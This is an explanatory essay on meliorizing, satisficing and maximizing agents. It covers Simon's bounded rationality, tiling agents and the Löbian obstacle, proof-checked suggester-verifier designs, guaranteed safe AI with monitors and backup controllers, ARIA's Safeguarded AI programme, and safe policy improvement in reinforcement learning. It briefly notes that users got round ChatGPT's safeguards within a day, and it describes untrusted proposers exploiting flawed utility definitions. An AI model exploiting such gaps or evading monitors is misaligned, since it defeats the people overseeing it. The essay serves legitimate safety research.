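# Agents that accept the first plan better than a default, and how safe they are

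## What the decision rules are and where they come from

A meliorizer is an agent that starts with a fallback plan and switches to the first plan it finds that it judges to be better. Maximizers and satisficers are better known. A maximizer picks the best plan available, and a satisficer accepts any plan that reaches a fixed target. The contrast between maximizing and satisficing goes back to economics and psychology in the 1950s. Meliorizing came up later, in work on artificial agents that can rewrite themselves, where it seemed to be a rule that a machine with limited computing power could follow.

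All three rules rank plans by expected utility. A plan is anything the agent could adopt, whether a single action, a policy for responding to events or a whole program. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of a plan is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the plan makes each outcome:

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × u(outcome)

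A plan with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 20 and a 50% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 10. If the plan also ruins something the utility function gives no weight to, its expected utility is still 10.

The default is the plan that the agent carries out if it accepts nothing better. The agent also has a proposer, which suggests plans in some order, and a verifier, which checks by proof, statistical test or trial whether a proposed plan beats the default. One program may play both roles, but it helps to distinguish them because they fail in different ways. The proposer may suggest strange or harmful plans, and the verifier may fail to reject them.

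With these parts in place, each rule is a short procedure.

- Maximizer: work out the expected utility of every available plan and carry out the one with the highest.
- Satisficer: fix a target. Take plans from the proposer one at a time and carry out the first whose expected utility reaches the target.
- Meliorizer: fix a default. Take plans from the proposer one at a time and carry out the first that the verifier finds better than the default. If the search ends without one, carry out the default.

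A repeated meliorizer makes each accepted plan its new default and keeps searching. Arbital's *Other-izing*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines meliorizing this way, as having a current policy and replacing it only with one that has higher expected utility.

### Five plans

Suppose the default is worth 10 and the satisficer's target is 25. The proposer has five plans, A to E, with expected utilities of 8, 12, 15, 30 and 100. Plan E has a severe side effect that the utility function omits, so 100 overstates its value.

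If the proposer offers the plans in order from A to E, the meliorizer rejects A, which is worse than the default, and takes B. The satisficer rejects A, B and C and takes D. The maximizer looks at all five and takes E. If the proposer offers them in order from E to A, all three agents take E.

| Order of search | Meliorizer | Satisficer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | B (12) | D (30) | E (100) |
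| E to A | E (100) | E (100) | E (100) |

The meliorizer avoids the side effect in the first search only because it stops before reaching E. E would have passed its test, since it beats the default by more than any other plan does. If the proposer shuffles the plans, the meliorizer takes whichever of B, C, D and E comes first, so it takes E a quarter of the time, while the satisficer takes E half the time.

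The satisficer's choice also depends heavily on its target. With a target of 65, halfway between D and E, it accepts only E, whatever order the options come in. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, use such a midpoint between the best and second-best options to treat optimizing as a special case of satisficing. With a target above 100, the satisficer can't accept any option. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, simulated an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of a reward. When its target was out of reach, the agent never settled on an option, and it lost less when it could adjust the target based on its results. A meliorizer in the same position can always go back to its default.

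### The test and the stopping rule

A meliorizer tests whether a plan beats the default, and its stopping rule is to take the first plan that passes. A method can use either the test or the stopping rule without the other, though people often treat them as one.

An agent could check all five plans against the default and carry out the best of those that pass. It would choose E in either order. This agent uses the meliorizer's test but behaves exactly like a maximizer, because a maximizer that counts the default among its options never chooses a plan with a lower expected utility than the default. A satisficer stops at the first plan that passes, as a meliorizer does, but it compares plans with a target instead of the default. With a target of 5, it would accept plan A, worth 8, and give up a default worth 10.

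Any promise that the agent will do no worse than its default depends on the test, while the hope that it will avoid extreme plans like E depends on the stopping rule and the order in which the proposer suggests plans.

Philosophers have mostly discussed satisficing as a rule for when to stop searching. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, points out that when someone already has a ranked list of options, it is hard to see why they would choose anything but the top one. Satisficing starts to make sense when they have to search for options. Schmidtz's example is a diner moving down a cafeteria line in search of a balanced and reasonably tasty meal. A satisficer takes the first adequate meal, while an optimizer keeps looking until the line ends or time runs out.

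An optimizer may also stop early if searching uses up time or other resources. On Schmidtz's account, a subtle optimizer multiplies the probability of finding something better by the utility of finding it, subtracts the utility lost by searching further, and stops when the result falls below zero. Both diners may end up with the same meal, but the optimizer needs an estimate of what is further down the line, while the satisficer only has to look at the tray in front of them. Schmidtz adds that finding the best point to stop also requires a search, which is hardly worth the trouble for a tube of toothpaste.

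Computer scientists have compared stopping rules while holding the test fixed. In local search, a program starts from some solution and improves it by small changes. *A Search for Nonlinear Balanced Boolean Functions by Leveraging Phenotypic Properties* (2023) describes the two usual versions. First-improvement accepts the first neighbouring solution that scores higher than the current one. Best-improvement scores all the neighbours and then moves to the best. Both repeatedly apply the meliorizer's test, with the current solution as the default. In that paper's problem, one change could raise the score by only 2, so there was little benefit in searching further after finding an improvement.

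Taking the first improvement found at each step can lead to a better final result than taking the best one available. *Heuristics for the Worst Optimal Value of Interval Transportation Problems* (2026) compares the two versions on shipping problems in which supplies and demands may vary within ranges. First-improvement looked at about 12 of the 39 available neighbours per step, while best-improvement looked at all 39. Over ten runs from random starting points, first-improvement found the better solution on every problem, because best-improvement soon got stuck at a point that no single change could improve. Stopping early at each step may therefore not keep an agent's final result moderate if the agent repeats its search.

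### Why a bounded agent cannot maximize

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the case against maximizing as a realistic rule in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He wrote that the textbook rule requires the chooser to attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome and put all the payoffs in one consistent order. The chooser must also know what each option will lead to, or at least how probable each result is. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations in choices of any complexity, or that they could.

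Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. A player can instead look for a move that leads to a clearly won position, check the opponent's replies, and drop the move if one of them spoils it. When Simon tried this on two positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. Two positions are a small sample, and Simon noted that the shortcut is worthwhile only if clearly won positions make up a good share of all the positions that are in fact won. Still, the gap between 10²⁴ and 100 is so large that faster hardware does little to close it. Forty years later, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that artificial intelligence had likewise taken as its foundation an ideal of perfect rationality that no real system can meet.

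Simon's solution was to simplify the payoff to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. For example, someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable treats any offer above that as satisfactory and any offer below it as unsatisfactory. This rule doesn't distinguish between $16,000 and $25,000, even though $25,000 is better. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at the same time, since buyers come one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next.

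Simon wrote that a psychologist would draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable prices at the seller's aspiration level, the result the seller has come to regard as good enough. An economist would draw it at the price that leaves the seller indifferent between selling and not selling. In the economist's version, the seller is effectively a meliorizer, because keeping the house is the default and the seller accepts the first offer that is better. More generally, a satisficer whose target equals the value of its default behaves like a meliorizer, except when a plan exactly ties with the default.

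Simon also worked out how a fully informed seller would set the acceptance price. Each day, it should equal the expected sale price if the seller rejects that day's offer and chooses well from then on. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that the seller must accept whatever comes on the last day. The last day's offer averages $15,000, so that is the acceptance price for the day before. On that day, there is an even chance of an offer above $15,000, averaging $17,500, and an even chance that the seller will wait for the last day's offer, averaging $15,000. The average of these two amounts is $16,250, which is the acceptance price two days before the last.

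Each day, the seller compares the offer with the value of waiting, but knowing that value requires nearly complete information about future offers. Simon suggested that real sellers instead start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

In a 1956 sequel, Simon considered the environments organisms live in and argued that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, optimize. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he looked back on both papers and described satisficing as ending the search at the first alternative that meets the aspiration level. That level rises where good alternatives are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. A meliorizer's bar instead sits at the value of the default, however hard or easy the search has been, and in a repeated meliorizer with a sound verifier it never falls.

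The 1955 paper doesn't explain how an agent chooses the order in which it considers its options, and the meliorizer has the same gap. Someone selling a house doesn't choose the order in which offers arrive, so "the first satisfactory one" has a precise meaning. But a chess player chooses which moves to look at first, and Simon conceded that without a theory of that order, it would be very hard to predict which of several winning moves the player would choose.

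### The word "meliorizing" and the objection to satisficers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff adopted the word "meliorizing", from the Latin *melior*, "better", in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft deals with agents that build successors or rewrite their own code. *Tiling Agents*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the underlying problem as how the first agent can trust that later ones will keep goals like its own. A plan for such an agent may be an entire new program, and the agent needs some criterion for approving it.

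To justify its choice, a maximizer would have to show that no other available plan does better, including plans it has never considered. A meliorizer only has to show that EU(new plan) > EU(default). Because the rule compares only two plans, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought it might suit a bounded agent. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement, uses a rule of the same form.

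This removes only part of the burden that Simon described. The agent no longer has to consider every plan, but it still has to evaluate two, and the expected utility of even one plan is a sum over every possible outcome. The agent can rank the two plans without calculating these sums if the new plan differs from the default at only one step and does better at that step.

A satisficer's check is easier still, since it only compares one plan with a fixed number. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected that the check is too permissive, because a satisficer may mix good plans with bad ones as long as the average meets the target. In a simple example from Arbital, the target is 0.95, plan X is worth 0.98 and plan Y is worth 0. Carrying out X with a probability of 97% and Y otherwise gives an expected utility of about 0.951, so the satisficer may accept a 3% chance of a worthless result when it could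 have had X for certain. The further the target is below the value of the best plan, the more room there is for bad plans in the mix. In the five-plan example, a lottery that carries out A four times in five and E the fifth time is worth 26.4, which meets the target of 25 even though A is worse than doing nothing new and E has the hidden side effect.

A meliorizer whose default is X rejects the mixture, because 0.951 is less than 0.98. But a meliorizer with a poor default, worth 10, will accept a lottery of 97% A and 3% E, worth 10.76, if it finds that lottery first. How much waste the rule prevents therefore depends on how good the default is. Arbital lists meliorizing among the unsatisfactory existing rules because meliorizing does not seem reflectively stable. An agent using it might do better, by its own standards, to switch to another rule.

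## The case that a proof of improvement makes an agent safe

The guarantee that a meliorizer will do no worse than its default is only as reliable as the verifier that compares the plans. In the strongest form of this guarantee, the agent leaves its default only when it has a mathematical proof that the new plan is at least as good. Nobody then has to trust the part of the agent that proposes plans. That part can be careless or far cleverer than the people who built it, because the agent won't adopt a plan without a valid proof.

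Fallenstein and Soares (2014) described this design in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* and called it the suggester-verifier architecture. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had published the draft on tiling agents a year earlier.

### The suggester-verifier architecture

The agent makes one observation and takes one action, which includes any change it makes to its own program. The designers supply a default policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. They also define EU(o, a), the expected utility of taking action a after observation o. The agent then works as follows.

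1. It passes its observation o to the proposer.
2. The proposer returns either an error or an action a with a formal proof that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default action).
3. The verifier checks the proof against the axioms and rules of a fixed theory T. This might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.
4. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise it takes the default action.

The agent never has to calculate either expected utility, because the proof can compare the two without assigning them numbers. This eases the burden that Simon described. The proposer does the hard work of finding a proof, and checking one is much easier.

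After any observation, the agent takes either the default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good. So if everything T proves is true, the agent does at least as well as its default. Fallenstein and Soares connect this to a goal of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a system that was "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A cautious default, such as doing nothing, makes the agent almost certainly not destructive, and the designers hope that the proposer will find actions that make it beneficial.

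The guarantee depends on T being sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If T is inconsistent, it proves every statement, and the verifier will pass any plan. The guarantee also depends on the definition of EU, which contains both the agent's utility function and its model of the world. A proof that plan E beats the default would be valid despite the plan's hidden side effect. So would a proof for a plan that looks good only because the world model is wrong. An untrusted proposer makes errors in the definition more dangerous, because it may search through many plans and find ones that have high EU but bad results in the real world.

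Even if everything is correct, the guarantee is only about averages. A plan with an even chance of yielding 20 or 0 has the same average as a default that always yields 10, so the plan passes, but half the time it does worse than the default.

The proof only has to show that the new action is "at least as good" as the default, so the test is slightly weaker than a meliorizer's and admits changes that bring no gain. Those changes would be harmless if the utility function covered everything that matters. Otherwise, the agent may replace a familiar default with a plan that has the same expected utility but differs in every respect the function ignores. Requiring a strict gain also causes trouble, since a Gödel machine's default is to keep running as a Gödel machine, and Fallenstein and Soares argue that it could not prove any action strictly better than that.

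### Building a successor of the same design

The agent can build a successor that has its own default, proposer and verifier. Suppose the first agent's default is worth 10. The successor will make one of two equally likely observations, and its default would earn 8 after one and 14 after the other, or 11 on average. If the successor never does worse than its default, building it is worth at least 11, so the first agent should accept the plan.

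In general, the proposer needs to prove this chain:

EU(build) = Σ P(o′) × EU′(o′, successor's action) ≥ Σ P(o′) × EU′(o′, successor's default action) ≥ EU(default)

Here o′ is the successor's observation and EU′ is expected utility at that later point. Fallenstein and Soares add a term to both sums for the chance that interference stops the successor from following its policy.

The last inequality compares two defaults, and the proposer is assumed to be able to prove it. The inequality between the sums is the designers' guarantee, applied to the successor. The designers justified that guarantee by saying that the agent acts only on proofs in T and that whatever T proves is true. To repeat their argument for the successor, the first agent must prove in T that whatever the successor's theory proves is true. It can't check the successor's proofs instead, because they don't exist yet.

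### Where the argument breaks

Löb's theorem, named after the logician Martin Löb, strictly limits this kind of trust. For any statement S, if a theory proves "if S has a proof in this theory, then S is true", it also proves S. A theory can therefore prove this guarantee only for statements it already proves.

The reasoning resembles the liar paradox. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose that the theory proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", and suppose also that L has a proof. That proof, together with a proof that it exists, yields a proof of S, so S is true. This shows that if L has a proof, then S is true, which is equivalent to L. The argument is therefore a proof of L, and S follows. Every step works inside the theory, and S could be any statement.

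The first agent doesn't know which action its successor will choose, so it needs to trust proofs about all of them. If both agents use T, Löb's theorem then implies that T proves every available action is at least as good as the successor's default, whatever the default is and whether or not this is true. Adding the general axiom of trust to T makes T inconsistent, because the axiom also covers the statement 0 = 1.

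If the designers use ZFC alone, without the axiom, the proof fails and the agent can't justify building a successor this way, even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle.

### The procrastination paradox

An example shows why designers shouldn't just assume the missing trust. An agent gets utility 1 if it ever presses a button, no matter when, and 0 if it never does. The default is to press the button now. The only alternative is to wait and face the same choice at the next step.

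The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or find a proof that waiting is still at least as good as pressing. If it trusts that proof, it concludes that it will eventually press the button in both cases. It therefore values waiting at 1, the same as pressing now, so waiting passes the test. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button and ends with 0, although its default was worth 1.

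The utility function and the model of the button were both correct. The agent failed because at each step it relied on pressing the button at the next one. The argument proves only that waiting is as good as pressing, so a verifier that required a strict gain would reject it. Requiring a strict gain wouldn't protect an agent with an inconsistent theory, though, because such a theory can prove strict gains too.

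The Löbian obstacle protects an agent that uses ZFC, because the agent cannot complete the argument for waiting and so takes its default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They also doubt that the problem is limited to formal proof, because the paradox can arise in almost the same form in a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues built partly to get around the obstacle.

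### Chains of theories

One way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker theory. In this scheme, T₀ is ZFC, and each later theory adds to the previous one the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent using T₇ can then trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reaches ZFC and can't justify another rewrite this way. Starting with a higher theory allows more rewrites, but they still run out, and each successor can prove less than its predecessor. Even an infinite starting level doesn't remove the limit, because every descending sequence of ordinals, the numbers that extend counting past infinity, comes to an end.

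Fallenstein had found a more promising chain in 2013, an endless sequence of theories in which each justifies trust in the next. An agent can then justify any number of rewrites, but the trust covers only statements that a checkable condition holds at every moment, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". If such a statement is false, a finite calculation can show that it is. The trust does not cover "the agent will eventually press the button", because no finite wait can refute that claim.

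To use this chain, Fallenstein and Soares replace the single expected utility with a sum of utilities over time, in which later steps count for less. This lets them restate "the new plan is at least as good" as a series of finite checks. Each check takes what the new plan has earned by some moment and adds the most it could earn afterwards. The total must be at least what the default has earned by any chosen moment. If the steps carry weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a plan that earns nothing in the first three steps can earn at most 1/8 afterwards, so it fails if the default has already earned 1/4. The method needs utilities and weights that a computer can calculate, and Fallenstein and Soares still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

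### Trust between expected utility maximizers

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents could trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched theorems to show this for agents that maximize expected utility. They define an agent as trusting its later self if, when it has the chance to modify that self, it doesn't prefer to.

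Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once and whose utility depends only on its outward behavior, not on how it thinks. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy without it produces the same behavior and has the same expected utility, so self-modification can never be strictly better.

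Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because a single calculation decides everything, so there is no later self to trust. A realistic agent does some of its thinking later, and its earlier self can't predict the answers. They therefore turned to an agent that chooses each response separately.

Such an agent may have a good reason to change itself. In their example, someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. An agent that expects to choose red on the other occasion will choose red on this one and miss the larger prize. The theorem has to assume that coordination problems like this don't arise. It also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response. The hardest assumption to accept is that the agent doesn't underestimate the value of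 its best action, even before it has worked out what that action is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

Under these assumptions, an agent that knows its own decision rule never strictly prefers to modify itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up note, relaxes the assumption about estimates. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, its preference for a self-modification is at most ε.

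This assurance differs from that of the suggester-verifier architecture, which compares the agent with a default its designers chose, whereas the 2025 theorems contain no default. They describe when a maximizer has no reason to change how it makes decisions, and a maximizer with a flawed utility function would have no reason to change that function either.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proof to check AI systems that act in the real world, such as those that drive cars or manage data centers. As in the suggester-verifier architecture, the check doesn't depend on how the AI came up with its plan or on anyone understanding its inner workings. The approach has the following parts.

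- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what the designers are unsure about.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. For a car, it might set an upper limit on the probability of a collision.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

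They argue against relying on tests because testers may miss a failure that users later find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A proof covers every situation that the world model allows, including those that no tester would think of.

The AI's plan passes if it meets the specification, even if a safer plan is available. The proof doesn't compare the plan with a default, so this test is closer to a satisficer's than to a meliorizer's. Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that can be satisfied completely, because a system that has satisfied it has no reason to keep optimizing for it.

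A default also has a role once the system is running. They recommend a monitor that watches for signs that the world model is inaccurate and, if it finds any, hands control to a backup system. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state. Unlike a proof alone, this setup can protect against mistakes in the proof's assumptions if the monitor notices them in time.

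### Is an accurate enough world model possible?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof shows that a plan is safe for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The plan is then safe with a probability of at least

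(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 0.1%, that probability is about 90% over 100 steps, but only 37% over 1,000. Keeping it at 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.001%. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is hard in unfamiliar situations. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving systems for limited periods and verifying them again before each renewal, which keeps n small.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that many of the most worrying scenarios in which people lose control of an AI assume that it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI can be that capable, they say, it is reasonable to assume that a sufficiently accurate world model is possible too. But a model inside a capable AI may be of little use to people who can't inspect it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy may trade off against interpretability, especially in models of human behavior.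 They propose that the model list a range of things a person might do and that the verifier check the plan against all of them. A wide range guards against surprises but leaves fewer plans that anyone can prove safe.

Their broadest reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is worthwhile because regulators and other outsiders can then challenge them, but it doesn't make the assumptions accurate enough to support a guarantee.

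Recent work supports parts of both positions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction isn't enough for safety, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of learned models, citing methods that measure how much accuracy a model loses when it simplifies the world, and others that use learned models to improve a policy with a safety guarantee.

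### What the research had produced by 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a program on this approach. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the program's original plan, described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep another AI within agreed limits and check proofs of its safety. The program was to demonstrate the idea in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

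The plan changed as general-purpose AI improved. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that ARIA would not fund a dedicated machine-learning team because many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive soon anyway. The program moved £18 million from that work to tools for modeling and proof. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its priority. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, judged in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

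The results ARIA describes are still some way from the original demonstration. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses. Other teams, listed in *Funded projects*, were developing languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. The program runs until the end of 2027, and its goals still include certifying a controller together with its monitor and backup.

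ARIA attributed the changes to the speed of AI progress and did not report that its world models had failed. The move to cybersecurity is therefore weak evidence for or against the objection, and it delays the harder test in power grids and other physical systems. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to check.

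## The case that improvement over a default can be guaranteed from data

A proof that a new plan beats the default depends on a world model that someone has to write and justify. But if the default has been in use for some time, its records show what followed each action, and a statistical test on those records can instead be used to estimate whether a different plan would do better. This gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, because the records may be unrepresentative by chance. Typically, the guarantee is 95% confidence that the new plan is at least about as good as the default.

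These methods come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its plan is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the record of one run, and its return is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.95, each reward counts for 95% as much as it would have one step earlier. A policy's value is its average return, which is its expected utility if the return is the utility function.

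Running a new policy to measure its value would expose people to it before anyone knows whether it is good. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the value from trajectories that the old policy produced. It usually uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to trajectories that the new policy would be more likely to produce than the old one. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the three actions in a trajectory, the trajectory gets a weight of 2³, or 8. Over ten actions the weight would be 1,024, so a few trajectories can dominate the estimate.

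Evaluating one policy is easier than finding the best one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the data only have to cover the situations that this policy leads to. One can then compute a confidence interval for the new policy's value and adopt the policy only if the whole interval lies above the old policy's value.

### Mixing in a little of a new policy

A standard way to improve a policy is to estimate the value of each action and switch, in every state, to the action with the highest estimate. Kakade and Langford (2002) pointed out in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that if the estimates are off by at most ε, the new policy may be worse than the old one by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a γ of 0.95, errors of 1% of the reward range could make the new policy worse by 38% of that range.

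Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, moves only a small part of the way to the proposed policy π′:

π_new = (1 − α) × π_old + α × π′

The algorithm first estimates the advantage A of the proposed policy. This is how much better its actions are than the old policy's, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. If A is positive and rewards lie between 0 and R, setting α to (1 − γ)A/4R ensures that

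value(π_new) − value(π_old) ≥ A²/8R

Suppose R is 1, γ is 0.95 and A is 0.1. Then α is 0.00125, so the agent follows the proposed policy about once in 800 steps, and the guaranteed gain is also 0.00125. The small α keeps the agent mostly in the states where the algorithm measured A. Switching fully to the proposed policy might take the agent to states where that policy does badly.

The mixture becomes the new default, and the algorithm gets another proposal. It stops when the estimated advantage falls below two thirds of a chosen tolerance t. Each accepted change raises the value by at least t²/72R, and the value can't exceed R, so the search ends after at most 72R²/t² proposals. For a tolerance of 10% of R, the limit is 7,200 proposals. Because the algorithm estimates each advantage from samples, these results hold with high probability, at a level the user chooses.

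The guarantee requires the algorithm to restart the agent in states drawn from a chosen distribution, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with patients or power stations. It applies only to the average value from those restart states, which may differ from the states where the agent normally starts. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that an update can't always improve the average from both sets of states, so a policy that meets the guarantee may be worse than the default in ordinary use.

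They still recommend spreading the restarts widely, because an agent may otherwise never reach the states where it could improve. In one of their examples, the agent moves along a line of about 50 states, and two of its three actions take it away from the goal. If it acted at random, it would need around 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal.

Kakade and Langford gave only small examples like this one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, later tried conservative policy iteration on a 4 × 4 grid where the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. The algorithm had not made a single change after 1,400 trajectories, where their plots ended.

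*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) extended the bound to policies that aren't mixtures, but its practical algorithm only approximates the version with the guarantee. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) noted that conservative policy iteration still had no version that kept its guarantee at each step when the agent has to approximate values, as it must in large problems.

### Testing one candidate on separate data

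Thomas and colleagues' own method, high-confidence policy improvement, needs no restarts. It uses existing trajectories and the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. The user sets a minimum value ρ₋ and an error rate δ, such as 5%.

1. It puts a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches for the policy with the highest estimated value among those that it predicts will pass the test, using only the training set.
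3. It uses the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on that candidate's value.
4. If the bound is at least ρ₋, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

The guarantee is

P(the algorithm returns a policy with a value below ρ₋) ≤ δ

Because ρ₋ is a fixed number, this is formally a satisficer's test. Thomas and colleagues turned it into a meliorizer's test by setting ρ₋ to the estimated value of the default. If that estimate is too low, a policy slightly worse than the default can pass.

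To calculate the bound, the algorithm scales the returns to lie between 0 and 1, applies the importance weights and caps each weighted return at a constant c, which is at least 1. For a test set of n trajectories,

bound = m − √(2v ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where m is the mean of the capped returns and v is their variance. Capping can only lower the mean, so it errs on the side of caution. Thomas and colleagues also tried two tighter bounds, which rely on approximations that may let the error rate exceed δ. In 100,000 simulated trials with δ at 5%, the formula above never overestimated the true mean, while the tightest alternative did so about 5% of the time.

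The test set must be separate from the training set because the candidate looked best on the training data partly by luck, and the same luck would inflate its result if it were tested on that data. The algorithm also tests only one candidate, since each additional test is another chance for a bad policy to pass. The guarantee assumes that the environment will respond to actions in the future as it did in the past.

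One experiment used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Thomas and colleagues ran 100 trials for each amount of data, with δ at 5%. With 50 trajectories, the formula never approved a change. With 900, the algorithm produced an improvement, and with 5,000 it went straight to an optimal policy. In a version that repeated the search as new data came in, fewer than 0.6% of the approved policies were worse than the minimum. The method also made no errors in ten trials on advertising data from a large company, but ten trials are too few to verify a 5% error rate.

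Thomas and others later generalized the design into what they call Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behavior, positive when the behavior is unacceptable, and the algorithm must ensure that

P(g(returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

If g is the default's value minus the new policy's value, this tests whether the new policy is better than the default. The user can add other measures, such as one for unfair treatment of a group, each with its own error rate.

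### Copying the default where data are scarce

High-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) proposed SPIBB, which decides separately for each action in each state. If the data contain fewer than N examples of an action in a state, the new policy copies the default's probability for it. The remaining probability goes to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.

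Suppose that in some state the default takes four actions with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and that the data contain few examples of the first two. The new policy keeps those two at 10% and 20% and gives the remaining 70% to the better of the other two.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is at least the default's value minus ζ, where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)) − estimated gain

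Here V is the largest possible size of a return, |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. The estimated gain is how much better the new policy does in a model built from the data. A larger N reduces the possible loss but leaves more of the default unchanged. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a known default, and data that the default produced.

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5 × 5 grid where the agent moved in the direction it chose only 75% of the time. The default policy had a value of 0.4, and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated a new dataset and trained a new policy on it 100,000 times, then averaged all the results and, separately, the worst 1%.

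Ordinary reinforcement learning beat the default on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even with a lot of data. The default took some actions so rarely that one or two lucky examples made them look good. SPIBB's worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the default's level, except for slight losses with a low N and only ten trajectories. A variant that can also make rarely observed actions less likely did better still, although it has no guarantee.

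Laroche and colleagues also broke one of their assumptions by collecting the data with a random policy. Both versions still did better than the competing methods, but they sometimes did worse than the default when N was 10 or less and the data contained 20 or fewer trajectories.

### Errors in the proofs and the cost of correct ones

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaced SPIBB's strict threshold with a budget. The new policy could differ from the default anywhere, but changes to poorly observed actions used up more of the budget. This version worked better than SPIBB in experiments and came with a proof of safety, which two later works cited.

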